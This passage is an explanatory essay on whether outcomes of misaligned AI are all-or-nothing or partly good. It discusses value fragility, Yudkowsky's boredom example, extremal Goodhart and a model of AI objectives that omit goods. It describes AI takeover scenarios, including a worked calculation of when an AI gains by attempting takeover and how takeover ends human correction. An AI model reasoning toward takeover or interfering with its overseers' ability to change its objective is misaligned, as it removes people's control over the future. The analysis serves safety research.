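# Are misaligned-AI outcomes all-or-nothing, or can they be partly good?

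## What it means for an AI outcome to be partly good

People who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about how bad a partial failure would be. Some expect the long-run future to be either very good or close to worthless, depending on whether the most powerful AI systems have the right goals. Others think many outcomes in between are possible. An AI with roughly the right goals might still bring about much of what people value, and an AI with badly wrong goals might at least leave people alive. Research that makes an AI's goals somewhat better may achieve nothing if only near-perfect goals help, but it may achieve a good deal if these intermediate outcomes are possible.

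### Alignment, superintelligence and takeover

Alignment is the degree to which an AI's goals match what its makers, or humanity, would want on reflection. The definition includes "on reflection" because people often ask for things they would reject if they saw the result. Writers often call an AI simply aligned or misaligned, which leaves out the question of what happens when it is partly aligned. Good behaviour is only indirect evidence of aligned goals, since an AI can behave well for reasons that stop applying once it has more power.

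A superintelligence is an AI system that far outperforms the best humans at all kinds of cognitive work. *The Problem*, an essay on smarter-than-human AI, gives some of the usual reasons to expect AI to far surpass human ability: computers already write prose and code orders of magnitude faster than people, they can have far larger working memories, and engineers (or the AI itself) can redesign a digital mind even after its release. Some philosophers doubt that the idea is coherent, because intelligence may be a bundle of separate abilities with no common scale. The dispute about outcomes doesn't really depend on whether they are right. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) describe the danger as coming from "extremely powerful" AI, and Cappelen and colleagues argue that even systems of roughly human-level intelligence could threaten humanity's survival.

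An AI takeover happens when misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power and humans can no longer correct them. This makes the AI's exact goals important, because nobody can fix a mistake in them afterwards. After a takeover, the AI might kill everyone, or it might "spare" existing humans, which here means leaving them alive whatever else it does with the universe.

### The two views

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, report that many people who expect superintelligent AI regard its outcomes as "effectively all-or-nothing", depending entirely on alignment. On this view, either humanity fails to align AI and permanently loses its power, or it succeeds and then uses AI to solve its other problems. As sources for the view, they cite a 2011 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, and Barnes's *Considerations on interaction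 between AI and expected value of the future* (2021). They add that someone who holds this view might conclude that nobody needs to prepare now for anything except alignment, because other problems won't matter if catastrophically misaligned superintelligence takes over, and aligned superintelligence can handle them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the all-or-nothing view, but almost all their objections concern outcomes where alignment succeeds. Some problems could arise before superintelligence. For example, a small group could use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country, and would then control the later, stronger systems. Some opportunities are also temporary. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it, which gives them reason to agree to share before the race is over. MacAskill and Moorhouse point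 out that once one of them has won, the winner has no such reason. The future could therefore be disappointing even if AI is aligned. These objections don't imply that a takeover by misaligned AI would be partly good, and MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025) lists misaligned takeover alongside human extinction among the "roughly zero-value" futures.

Here, "all-or-nothing" means only that outcomes are either very good or nearly worthless, with little in between. The main support for this view is value fragility, the claim that a future strongly optimised for values slightly different from one's own is worth little by one's own values. A person can hold the all-or-nothing view and still agree with MacAskill and Moorhouse that there is more to prepare for than alignment.

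On the graded view, outcomes of substantial intermediate value are possible and reasonably likely. The arguments for it differ. A main claim of *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* is that "Humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence", though the essay deliberately states its claims in their strongest form, without caveats. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett instead changes what counts as good. He values the satisfaction of an AI's preferences for their own sake, even where he strongly disagrees with its values, and he would give unaligned AIs legal standing and some control of the future, much as people already do with their children. His view, unlike the claim about survival, gives a reason to assign considerable value to a future in which humans had little influence.

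The labels fit some well-known positions badly. The companion site for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a page titled *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?* The page's answer is "No". Alignment need not be perfect for excellent long-term results, because a builder who understood the work well enough could leave some tolerance for error. Yet the same page denies that "partially aligned" or even "mostly aligned" AIs would produce partly or mostly okay outcomes. On this view, imperfect alignment can be enough for a very good outcome, but anything below the required level brings disaster. In the terms used here, that is still close to an all-or-nothing view.

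### Survival, value and small improvements

Much of the confusion comes from running together three questions:

- Do humans survive?
- How much of the long-run future is good?
- Does slightly better alignment make the outcome slightly better?

A short example pulls them apart. Suppose a misaligned AI takes over, kills nobody, and leaves the Earth to its inhabitants, who go on living about as well as they do now. It then converts every other planet and star within its reach into machinery for computing digits of pi, a goal it picked up by accident in training. Everyone lives. But the cosmic endowment, meaning all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could eventually reach and use, has gone almost entirely to something worthless. (Barnett might object to "worthless" if the AI has preferences that count morally. Suppose it does not.)

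If the AI's makers do slightly better, so that it cares a little more about people and leaves them Mars as well, those people benefit, but the share of the endowment that does anyone any good hardly changes. If the improvement instead changes the AI's goal from computing digits of pi to computing digits of some other number, it helps nobody. So in this case people survive, but almost none of the long-run future is good. Whether a small improvement matters depends on which part of the AI's goals improves and on whether one is counting lives or galaxies.

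Whether the example describes a partly good outcome depends on the value of bare survival, in which humans live on but hold almost no power or resources. People differ widely on how much that is worth. A parent may see the survival of everyone now alive as most of what matters, while someone who gives equal weight to all the lives the endowment could support may see it as negligible.

Even a future without any takeover can fall far short. MacAskill illustrates this with figures close to his own views, in which the chance of survival this century is above 80% and the future, given survival, is worth less than 10% of the best feasible one. By "survival" he means avoiding a near-total loss of value, whether through extinction or permanent disempowerment, so the people in the pi example would be alive but would not have survived in his sense. If we treat his limits as exact numbers, removing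 every threat to survival adds a 20% chance of a future worth 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making the surviving futures as good as possible adds an 80% chance of gaining the missing 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. The inputs are guesses, and the comparison leaves out how hard either task would be, but it shows that we may learn little about how much of the possible value was realised from knowing that humanity survived.

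### The kinds of outcome

It helps to have the main possibilities in a row, from the least that humans could be left with to the most.

1. **Extinction.** No humans remain.
2. **Survival in confinement.** The AI keeps some or all people alive, but decides where and how they live. They have no meaningful say over their own future.
3. **Survival with a small share of resources.** People run their own affairs on Earth, or perhaps in the solar system, and the AI holds the rest. The pi example belongs here.
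4. **Shared control.** Humans and AI systems both have real influence over the long-run future.
5. **Full success.** Humanity can still correct its AI systems, and most of the cosmic endowment goes to what people would want on reflection.

Humans and AI could share control to very different degrees. Vinding observes in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* that being "in power" can mean anything from mostly to absolutely in power. A democratic government is arguably mostly in power in its own society, and even North Korea's government falls well short of absolute power. An AI with as much power as an elected government would leave people far more control than an AI takeover would, although both might be described as AI being in charge.

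The list ranks outcomes by how much humans keep, which need not match exactly how good the outcomes are. Confinement could be worse than extinction if the confined people suffered badly enough. The list also doesn't specify how many people die. An AI could kill billions of people while seizing power and then leave the survivors a continent or a planet, so estimating deaths in a takeover is different from estimating where on the list the world ends up.

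Philosophers have used "destroying humanity" to mean more than extinction. Cappelen and colleagues distinguish four outcomes: extinction; near-extinction, in which the population stays drastically reduced for thousands of years; loss of autonomy, in which people can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny; and loss of control, in which AI systems rule politically but may leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. They count the first three as humanity not surviving, but not loss of control alone. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, a commentary on their paper, uses the phrase the same way and makes explicit that powerful AI must be among the causes. On these definitions, survival in confinement would normally count as AI "destroying humanity" even if everyone lived, so a published probability that AI will destroy humanity is not a probability that everyone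 will die.

Authors draw the boundary in different places. Svarc mentions a scenario from the original paper in which AI systems take control of world government but otherwise leave humans to flourish. Cappelen and colleagues count this as humanity surviving. If the AI's rule were permanent, MacAskill's definition would seem to count the same future as a failure, because humanity would be permanently disempowered. Both usages are acceptable, but comparing their probabilities directly would be misleading because they cover different outcomes.

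### The payoff curve

The easiest way to think about small improvements is to plot the value of the outcome against how well AI is aligned. This graph is called the payoff curve. The horizontal axis runs from goals that have nothing to do with what humans want to goals that match it exactly. The vertical axis runs from worthless to the best feasible future, which MacAskill and Moorhouse define, for their own purposes, as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They call a future "near-best" if it has at least 90% of that value and "mostly-great" if it has at least 50%, so their scale allows for partly good outcomes.

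On the all-or-nothing view, the curve is a step. Value stays near zero until alignment reaches some high level, then jumps. The position on the book's companion site corresponds roughly to a step where the jump comes somewhat before perfect alignment. The simplest graded view is a slope, where each improvement in alignment improves the outcome somewhat. The curve could also have two steps. At some modest level of alignment the AI begins to spare humans, so value rises, then stays level until alignment is good enough for the large jump. The height of the first step depends on the value of bare survival, and it may be negligible to someone who cares mainly about the cosmic endowment.

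Suppose, for illustration, that a project could raise alignment from 60 to 70 on a scale of 100. If the outcome has no value until alignment reaches 95, the project changes nothing. If value rises in proportion to alignment, the project adds a tenth of the best feasible value. If value rises to an intermediate plateau at 65, the project may save everyone alive but leave the rest of the universe as worthless as before.

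The curve might also dip below zero, so that some improvements in alignment make matters worse. In the comments under Barnes's post, one participant describes alignment as a tiny target with a "deep pit" around it. In the pit, an AI that is almost aligned keeps people alive but shuts them out of some important part of what they value, and their lives go badly as a result. Another commenter replies that failed attempts at alignment would usually produce a universe without people, because "person" is a complicated concept and a flawed goal would probably not be tied to it. The exchange is informal and not based on a model.

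*Friend or Foe* (2025), a model of delegating medical treatment decisions to an AI whose alignment is unknown, considers only complete alignment and complete misalignment, and leaves "partial alignment" as an open question. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) treats alignment as a number and examines how high it must be before an AI will agree to let humans have a given share of resources. The AI gives up some progress towards its own goal by leaving humans their share, and a more capable AI gives up more for the same share. As the AI's loss grows without limit relative to what humans gain, the alignment required approaches 1, a perfect match. If the AI can fully satisfy its goal, the requirement stays bounded. The model also separates nominal alignment from the alignment that determines whether the AI agrees, which is lower when the AI cares about a measurable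 stand-in for human welfare. Because the alignment required depends on capability, any curve relating alignment to how well people fare has to assume some level of AI capability. Imperfect goals that leave people a comfortable share under a weak AI may leave them nothing if the AI is strong.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) give a formal counterpart to the vertical axis in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They call an AI's goal "η-catastrophic" (η is the Greek letter eta) if the expected value of the world to humans ends up no higher than η as the AI's power to pursue that goal grows without limit. The level η can lie anywhere from the worst possible value to just below the best, so a catastrophe in this sense may still leave a good deal of value.

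Even if we knew the shape of the curve, we still wouldn't know where on the horizontal axis the first superintelligent systems will fall. Someone who accepts a gentle slope could still expect a nearly worthless future because they expect alignment to go very badly, while someone who accepts a sharp step could still be optimistic.

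## A future that lacks one human value: Yudkowsky's boredom example

Much of the case for treating misaligned-AI outcomes as all-or-nothing goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He argues that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it derive reliably and in detail from human morals.

Yudkowsky would welcome an unfamiliar future, such as a galactic civilisation of strange beings who trade in goods nobody can now imagine and whose life stories he could never understand. But he thinks that even this attractive strangeness will only come about if someone wants it. Valuable things appear because an agent that values them acts to produce them. If no agent with any power has the relevant value, nobody will produce those things, or notice that they are missing and restore them.

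### The best experience, repeated for ever

Yudkowsky's main example is a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, which he defines as the desire not to do the same thing over and over. The mind works out which experience is best, then replays it everywhere it can reach until the end of time.

The experience may be full of affection and beauty, and its first playing may be as good as any hour a person has ever lived. But someone who cares about variety will think that the millionth identical playing adds almost nothing. The mind has used the whole cosmic endowment to make copies, so the total value is roughly that of one excellent hour, when the same resources could have supported an enormous number of different lives.

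Yudkowsky gives two more cases. In one, a mind knows which feelings people enjoy but not that people want the feelings to be about something real. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. In the other, a mind has every human value except valuing conscious experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. He admits he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible, because he is still partly confused about consciousness.

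*Complexity of value*, a reference page on the web forum LessWrong, compares a future that lacks one human value to a phone number with one wrong digit. Dialling nine of ten digits correctly does not connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. The analogy illustrates a step-shaped payoff curve well, but it gives no independent reason to believe in one, because telephone digits work only in combination. Values might instead be like entries in an address book, where losing one of ten still lets you reach nine friends.

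Losing some human values might ruin the whole future, as one wrong digit ruins a phone number, while losing others might do only limited damage, like one wrong entry in an address book. Boredom is plausibly the first kind, because it affects how an agent pursues everything else it values. Without it, the future could be a single repeated hour, even if that hour contained love, beauty and friendship. A taste for salty food seems to be the second kind, because a future without it would have worse food but otherwise be much the same.

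### Would any capable agent get bored anyway?

One reply to the example is that no capable agent would behave like this, because an agent that never tries anything new gets stuck with second-rate methods. An agent has to explore to do science, build spacecraft or find new sources of energy, and evolution presumably gave people boredom for that reason. On this view, a superintelligence would develop something like boredom even if its makers didn't build it in.

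Yudkowsky's answer, which he gives at more length in *In Praise of Boredom* (also 2009), relies on the difference between instrumental and terminal values. An agent values something instrumentally if it wants that thing as a means to something else, and terminally if it wants that thing for its own sake. Boredom may have spread among our ancestors because exploring helped them survive, but people now want novelty even when it gets them nothing else. An agent that wants novelty only as a means will stop exploring once exploring no longer helps it get the other things it wants.

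How long that is depends on what computer scientists call the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. A person who has just moved to a town benefits from trying many restaurants, because they can return to a good one for years. On their last night before leaving, they should probably go back to the best one they have found. The benefit of further search is roughly the expected improvement multiplied by the time left to use it, so a rational agent searches less when improvements become small and rare.

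Yudkowsky applies this to a paperclip maximiser, the standard example of an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. At first it devotes a lot of resources to finding better ways to harvest stars and make paperclips. As research yields less, it gradually shifts to manufacturing, always using the best method it knows. A mind that wants the best experience could do the same. If it had a billion years, it could explore for the first million and spend the remaining 99.9% of its time repeating the best experience it has found.

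The searching also doesn't have to be part of anyone's life. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who all play the most exciting level of the most exciting video game ever discovered, while AIs without consciousness look for a better one. This helps answer a harder version of the objection, in which rivals or a changing environment force a civilisation to keep inventing for ever. Its machines could do the inventing while its inhabitants kept replaying the same level.

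His answer assumes that the returns to search diminish. If the space of possible experiences is so large that a search keeps turning up much better ones, the mind would keep moving on, and its future would be less dull than the example suggests. Yudkowsky doesn't rule this out. But the novelty might not be the kind that people care about. Human boredom is selective. People tire of replaying one game level, even if the pixels change colour, but they don't tire of breathing or thinking. An agent that counted a new colour as a new experience could explore endlessly and still seem to us to be repeating itself.

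So the objection shows that nearly any capable agent will explore, but not that it will want varied lives, which would have to be true for the reply to work.

### What the example claims

Yudkowsky claims that there is more than one human value whose loss, on its own, would leave the future worthless. But he also writes, "Not every single blow will shatter all value", a qualification that people often drop when they repeat his conclusion. Even if he is right, losing any one of a great many other values might do only modest damage.

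It is therefore a further step to say that a roughly aligned AI would produce a worthless future. One has to add that its errors will probably hit a value of the critical kind. Suppose there are ten such values, and a training method captures each with 90% probability, independently of the others. The chance of capturing all ten is about 35%. If the method improves to 95% for each, the chance rises to about 60%. These numbers are invented, but they show that every individual future could be either excellent or worthless while better alignment work still improved the odds smoothly. (If the errors tend to occur together, the numbers change but the point stands.)

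All three examples also remove an entire value, which is different from getting a value slightly wrong. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), repeats the AI researcher Katja Grace's observation that these are rather particular ways for values to be slightly different. He also notes that Yudkowsky sometimes makes a broader claim. Yudkowsky expects that if someone began to mutate an exact specification of worthwhile happiness, the value of the resulting future would fall off rapidly, but the boredom example alone doesn't support that.

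Boredom seems to come in degrees, since a being might tire of an experience after having it twice or two thousand times. *In Praise of Boredom* considers aliens whose boredom is stricter or laxer than ours. If it were much stricter, their civilisation would seem needlessly chaotic to us, because they would never play one game long enough to get good at it. If it were similar enough to ours, each civilisation might find the other worth visiting. Yudkowsky lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities he would put first, and suggests that we might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved "just these few things". So a future with quite different values could still be worth a good deal, though he would say that an AI is unlikely to end up with those three by accident.

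People also disagree about how bad the repeated future is. Some of Carlsmith's friends endorse values on which endlessly repeating the best experience is fine, or on which life inside a machine that simulates experiences is as good as real life. For them, the mind without boredom has lost little or nothing. An early commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* doubted that its account of boredom applies to people in general, arguing that many are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year and want novelty mainly as a mark of status. The payoff curve may therefore have a step for some people but not for others.

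Part of this disagreement concerns the scale used to measure a future's value. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) asks how easily a single flaw could remove most of the future's possible value. It concludes that a near-ideal future is probably not easy to reach, but allows that futures well short of the ideal could be wonderful in absolute terms. If such a future falls far enough short of the best, one should still prefer a 60–40 gamble between the best outcome and extinction to a guarantee of that future, which many people would find hard to accept. A universe of repeated bliss could likewise be much better than an empty one and still be close to zero on a scale that runs up to the best feasible future.

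### Three premises

The boredom example is an illustration and needs a more general argument to support it. The closest thing to a formal argument Carlsmith has seen comes from work on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people aim at it. The relevant variant, "extremal Goodhart", goes roughly as follows.

1. A set of slightly wrong values agrees fairly well with the true values across a limited range of situations.
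2. An extreme optimiser searches a vastly larger range.
3. Across the larger range, the agreement breaks down.
4. The fact that a state is the best possible by the wrong values then gives no evidence that it is good by the true ones. By the true values, we should expect it to be about as good as a state picked at random.
5. A random arrangement of matter and energy is worth almost nothing to most people.

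Carlsmith doesn't regard this as airtight. In particular, someone has to say when and why the agreement in the third step breaks down. (There are formal models that address part of this question by leaving some goods out of an AI's objective.)

Getting from here to a forecast about AI takes three separate premises:

- **Divergence.** This is value fragility itself, applied to any two slightly different sets of values.
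- **Lasting difference.** Minds that start with slightly different desires still differ after they have thought carefully about what they want.
- **Extreme optimisation.** Powerful agents will in fact pursue their goals as hard as value fragility supposes.

Even if Divergence is true, and any two distinct sets of final values would lead to very different universes, minds that start with somewhat different desires might settle on identical values. They would be like balls released on the slopes of a wide valley, which all roll to the same lowest point. If there were only a few such valleys, an AI's makers would only have to get it into the right one, and the payoff curve would have a wide plateau at the top.

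Two agents might also disagree forever without much loss to one of them. Suppose one wants at least one cathedral to exist and the other wants as many as possible. The first will be content with the second's ideal future, but the second will be badly disappointed with the first's. Divergence can also fail when a person doesn't mind a random universe. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering might be satisfied with lifeless matter, so the fifth step wouldn't apply to them.

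Extreme optimisation is a prediction about behaviour, and it could be false even if the other two premises are true. An AI might have goals it can satisfy with few resources, or its power might be limited. Carlsmith describes Yudkowsky as expecting that something will drive the accessible universe hard in its favoured direction unless civilisation collapses or people coordinate very actively to prevent it. How hard an AI must optimise before it does damage depends on how wrong its values are. Making paperclips does nothing for people even at a modest scale, whereas an assistant with a slightly wrong idea of helpfulness might do well in most ordinary situations.

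Suppose a superintelligence has taken over and its final values are slightly wrong. The conclusion that the future will be nearly worthless then requires divergence and extreme optimisation, but not lasting difference, because the values are already final. The conclusion that a small mistake in training would be enough to ruin the future requires all three, because without lasting difference the AI's own reflection might correct the mistake.

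Yudkowsky, in a passage Carlsmith quotes, argues that we should expect no such correction. A mind with a false belief makes predictions that fail, which can expose the error. Goals aren't tested in this way, so a mind that resolves its inconsistencies could end up with any of a huge number of goals. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* examines a more hopeful hypothesis about people, that under reasonably good conditions most of those with power would come to understand what makes the future good and would want to pursue it. If that were right, even a global dictator might have a good chance of bringing about a mostly-great future. Extending the hypothesis to AI systems would take another argument, because it isn't clear that an AI would start with values that lead it to the same conclusions.

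The prediction that an AI will attempt a takeover doesn't strictly depend on its values diverging from ours. Suppose an AI rates a future run by humans at 99, its own successful takeover at 100 and a failed attempt at 0. It gains by trying if its chance of success is above 99%. Divergence matters when takeover is risky. If the AI's values diverge from ours, the same fragility that would make its future worthless to us may lead it to rate the human-run future at 1, and then any chance of success above 1% is enough.

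### Does the argument also apply between humans?

The extremal Goodhart argument starts from two sets of values that differ slightly. Any two people have such values, so the argument isn't specific to AI. The economist Robin Hanson had already asked whether humans in the far future would have values as foreign to us as an AI's. Carlsmith goes further and asks whether most people are paperclip maximisers relative to one another.

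He gives some reasons to worry. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The two groups may think alike, argue in the same places and agree about most practical questions. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, and negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Classical utilitarians could also disagree among themselves about which kind of pleasure is best. And people want many things for themselves or their families, so even two people with the same psychology have different goals.

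If every difference matters, a person should distrust everyone else with unlimited power, and even their own future self, since reading a book or falling in love might change their values a little. Carlsmith calls this outlook "an even deeper atheism", because it extends Yudkowsky's distrust of gods and AIs to every other mind. He says it isn't Yudkowsky's view, and he doesn't hold it himself. He thinks a great many humans would use that power to create something far better than paperclips.

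The extension is a serious problem for a strong version of value fragility, on which any difference in values destroys nearly all value, because most people would expect a kind and thoughtful friend with unlimited power to produce something much better than an empty universe. A defender of Yudkowsky could reply that human values are similar enough to avoid the problem, or become so on reflection. But Carlsmith points out that this is a substantive empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended properly. The defender would also be conceding that some difference is tolerable, which leaves open whether an imperfectly aligned AI could have values that are close enough.

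The narrower claim survives, since a friend with unlimited power may do well precisely because the friend gets bored, cares about what is real and is conscious. The fact that people with different values get along now is only weak evidence about either version of the claim, because nobody has ever had the power to rearrange galaxies. People live under laws, rivalries and limits on what any one of them can do. Carlsmith suggests that the problem with AI may therefore have as much to do with the balance of power as with values.

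### Would many competing AIs help?

Carlsmith doubts that a world of many AIs, none of them dominant, would be safe if none had the right values, though that suggestion can encourage this hope. If one AI maximises paperclips, another staples and a third thumbtacks, they may trade and bargain very successfully and fill the universe with office supplies. This might be better than paperclips alone, but it is hard to see why it would be much better.

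Suppose a thousand AIs, all without boredom, divide the universe equally and each picks a different favourite experience. The universe then contains a thousand excellent experiences instead of one, still almost nothing compared with what it could have held. If one of the AIs instead had the full set of human values, a thousandth of the universe would go well. That would be an intermediate outcome, vast in absolute terms though a tiny share of the whole, but it depends on at least one AI having the right values and keeping its portion. AIs that came out of similar training might all lack the same value.

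A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objects that this way of thinking would also count against every human birth, since each one adds someone with different values and reduces everyone else's share of power. Yet the commenter argues that few people would be better off, even selfishly, on an Earth with 800 million inhabitants instead of 8 billion. The commenter also sees no reason why a world of 80 billion agents, 90% of them human-level AIs, should be worse for people than the present one, but adds that it could go very badly if the AIs were warlike, stood outside human culture or formed a natural coalition against people.

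Those exceptions cover most of what worries Yudkowsky. New people usually need things from their neighbours and join institutions that protect the weak. On Yudkowsky's model, humans would have almost nothing to offer far more powerful AIs, which could reach agreements among themselves and leave humans out. Carlsmith is sympathetic to this view, and concludes that whatever is good needs enough power to protect itself, though not enough to rule everything.

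## A machine told to maximise an incomplete list of goods

According to the extremal Goodhart argument, slightly wrong values diverge from the true ones when a powerful agent optimises for them. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) offers an explanation of why this happens when an AI's objective leaves out some of what people care about. The paper compares the problem to King Midas's wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. Midas wanted gold, but he also wanted to eat, and his wish didn't mention food.

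### The model and its main theorem

A human cares about L attributes of the world. A state of the world is a list of numbers, s = (s₁, s₂, …), one for each attribute.

- A state is physically possible if C(s) ≤ 0. The function C rises with every attribute, so once the world is at the limit, more of one attribute means less of another.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible level, written bᵢ for attribute i.
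- The human's utility, U(s), rises with every attribute.
- The AI's objective, Ũ, depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. The AI moves the world from one possible state to another and eventually pushes Ũ as high as it can go.

If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the AI's objective ends at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the AI could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, and get a higher score, so the state wouldn't be final. This happens even if the AI isn't hostile to the missing attributes, as long as it has another use for the resources they consume.

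Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this needn't be a bad outcome, since the lowest level of an attribute might be tolerable. Their main theorem gives conditions under which it must be bad. Choose any level of utility u, however low. The AI is certain to bring the human down to u or below if two conditions hold:

1. For every level of utility, the set of possible states that reach it is compact. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
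2. At least one missing attribute can fall far enough. How far depends on u and on the AI's objective.

The first condition is also necessary. Without it, an AI could pursue some incomplete objective to the limit while utility kept returning to a decent level. Diminishing returns make the condition fairly plausible. It holds, for example, when the benefits and costs of the attributes add up, costs never become negligible, and the utility from each extra unit of an attribute, relative to its cost, keeps falling and approaches zero.

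Their example is a system that recommends posts or videos. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100, because users have limited attention. The AI's objective includes only revenue and engagement quality. The system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being. Utility rises for a while, levels off, and then falls below where it began.

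The final state in this example is less dire than the theorem might suggest. If the AI maximises the sum of its two attributes, each ends at about 7.1 and the other two, diversity and well-being, end at zero, for a total of 14.1. The best possible state has all four at 5, for a total of 20, so the designer loses about 30% of the achievable total. The theorem's unlimited losses require a missing attribute to fall without limit, but here the squares in the constraint keep diversity and well-being from going below zero.

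### Ten goods and ten units of resources

A simpler example shows how much the outcome depends on how a missing good affects total value. Ten units of resources are divided among ten goods, and none can get less than zero. The best arrangement gives each good one unit. The AI's objective lists only nine of the goods and treats them equally, so the tenth gets nothing and each of the others gets 10/9 of a unit, or about 1.11.

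If total value is the sum of the square roots of the ten amounts, the result is 9 × √(10/9) ≈ 9.49, against a best possible 10, so omitting a good loses about 5% of the possible value. If total value is instead the product of the ten amounts, the same allocation gives 0, against a best possible 1.

| Goods in the AI's objective | Value if the square roots add up | Value if the goods multiply |
|---|---|---|
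| 1 of 10 | 3.16 (32% of the best) | 0 |
| 5 of 10 | 7.07 (71%) | 0 |
| 9 of 10 | 9.49 (95%) | 0 |
| 10 of 10 | 10 (100%) | 1 (100%) |

Economists call goods substitutes when more of one can make up for less of another, and complements when each is of little use without the others, like left and right shoes. If a machine's list is nearly complete, little is lost when the goods are substitutes, but the outcome is worthless when they are complements. If we measure alignment by the number of goods listed, the payoff in the middle column of the table rises early and then levels off, while the payoff in the right-hand column jumps only when the list is complete. Yudkowsky's mind without boredom belongs in the right-hand column, at least for people who think that repetition ruins everything else.

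Even when total value is a sum, the lack of one good can make it very low. If total value is the sum of the goods' logarithms, it ranks states in the same order as the product does and falls without limit as any one good approaches zero. Or suppose the tenth good is freedom from pain, which can go far below zero if the AI finds causing pain useful. Then even the square-root world could be much worse than an empty one, because the loss from the tenth good could outweigh the value of the other nine. How bad an omission is therefore depends on how low the missing good can go and how much harm it does at that level.

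### Two ways to limit the damage

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two changes to the set-up that would let the AI do some good. One is to forbid the AI to affect anything missing from its objective. Every missing attribute then stays at its starting level, so any gain for the AI is also a gain for the human, as long as the AI values the listed attributes correctly.

Suppose that in the ten-goods world each good starts with half a unit and five units are unused. The restricted AI leaves the tenth good at half a unit and divides the other 9.5 units among the nine goods on its list. The sum of square roots rises from 7.07 to 9.95, and the product rises from about 0.001 to 0.81. An unrestricted AI would have reduced the product to zero.

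Telling the AI what to leave alone is hard because it seems to require a list of everything people care about, and they left out the tenth good because they couldn't write that list. Researchers have tried penalising an AI for changing the world in general, which doesn't require a list, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do robustly. A penalty on all large changes would presumably also discourage an AI from ending malaria.

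The other remedy is for the human to check the state of the world at regular intervals and either give the AI a new objective or switch it off. This alone guarantees nothing, because in the worst case the AI destroys a vast amount of a missing attribute for a tiny gain in a listed one before anyone can react, and the human does best to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the AI is efficient, meaning that it reduces missing attributes only to free resources for listed ones. The human can then list whichever attributes would currently add the most utility per unit of resources. Small steps towards that objective are sure to help, because they move resources to things the human currently cares about more. The human changes the list once the balance has shifted.

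These gains can run out before the world reaches its best state. In the model, combining the remedies achieves that state. At each step the human lists only the most and the least pressing attributes, and the AI trades one for the other while holding the rest fixed.

Regular correction works only if the AI changes the world slowly enough for people to notice and respond, and does not interfere with their ability to change its objective. A takeover, by definition, ends that ability. Correction could therefore make a badly incomplete objective fairly harmless before a takeover, but not afterwards.

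### The value of the future as a product

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, one of the essays in MacAskill's *Better Futures*, makes the multiplying case for the long-run future. It starts from what it calls common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion happy people are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War is over, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. Many people would regard this as close to ideal, but the essay describes several ways in which it could still fall far short:

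- The civilisation might stay in one solar system when it could have filled a galaxy with flourishing lives.
- It might treat digital minds as property, even though they far outnumber biological people.
- It might act on the wrong account of well-being, producing blissful beings who achieve nothing when achievement matters, or the reverse.
- It might ban the most valuable goods because they seem unnatural.

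The essay suggests we can treat value as the product of many such factors, so a future has to do well on nearly all of them. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a forum post with the same argument, adds that most of these issues have no safe option that would be great on most reasonable moral views.

Suppose each factor runs from 0 to 1. A future that scores 0.9 on each of ten factors achieves only 35% of the best feasible value, and seven factors are enough to bring it below half. The loss comes from many small shortfalls, rather than from something missing as in the ten-goods example. Partial failures like these fit a graded view. If each factor failed either completely or not at all, like the critical values in Yudkowsky's argument, the product would fit an all-or-nothing view.

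Some of the factors literally multiply. Total well-being is the number of lives times their average well-being, so a civilisation with a hundredth of the possible lives has a hundredth of the possible total, other things equal. It is less obvious that a banned good works this way. A future that prohibited one wonderful kind of experience would lose that experience, but people could still have friends and make discoveries. My guess is that some factors multiply and others don't, but a few true multipliers are enough to cause large losses.

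*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critical forum post, objects that factors between 0 and 1 leave out futures that are worse than nothing, which its author thinks we could easily produce. The post also notes that the model becomes extreme with hundreds of factors, when an average future might be worth 10⁻²⁰ of a near-best one. Multiplying about 440 factors of 0.9 gives that figure. This is a reason to be careful about how finely one divides the future into factors, since splitting one consideration into five shouldn't lower the future's estimated value.

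MacAskill's argument is mainly about what people would do with the future. People can have a good chance of hitting a narrow target if they aim at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* illustrates this with aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, but aircraft are common because engineers try to build them. A misaligned AI that has taken over is less likely to hit the target, because at least some of the factors are not among its goals.

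### When the objective contains random errors

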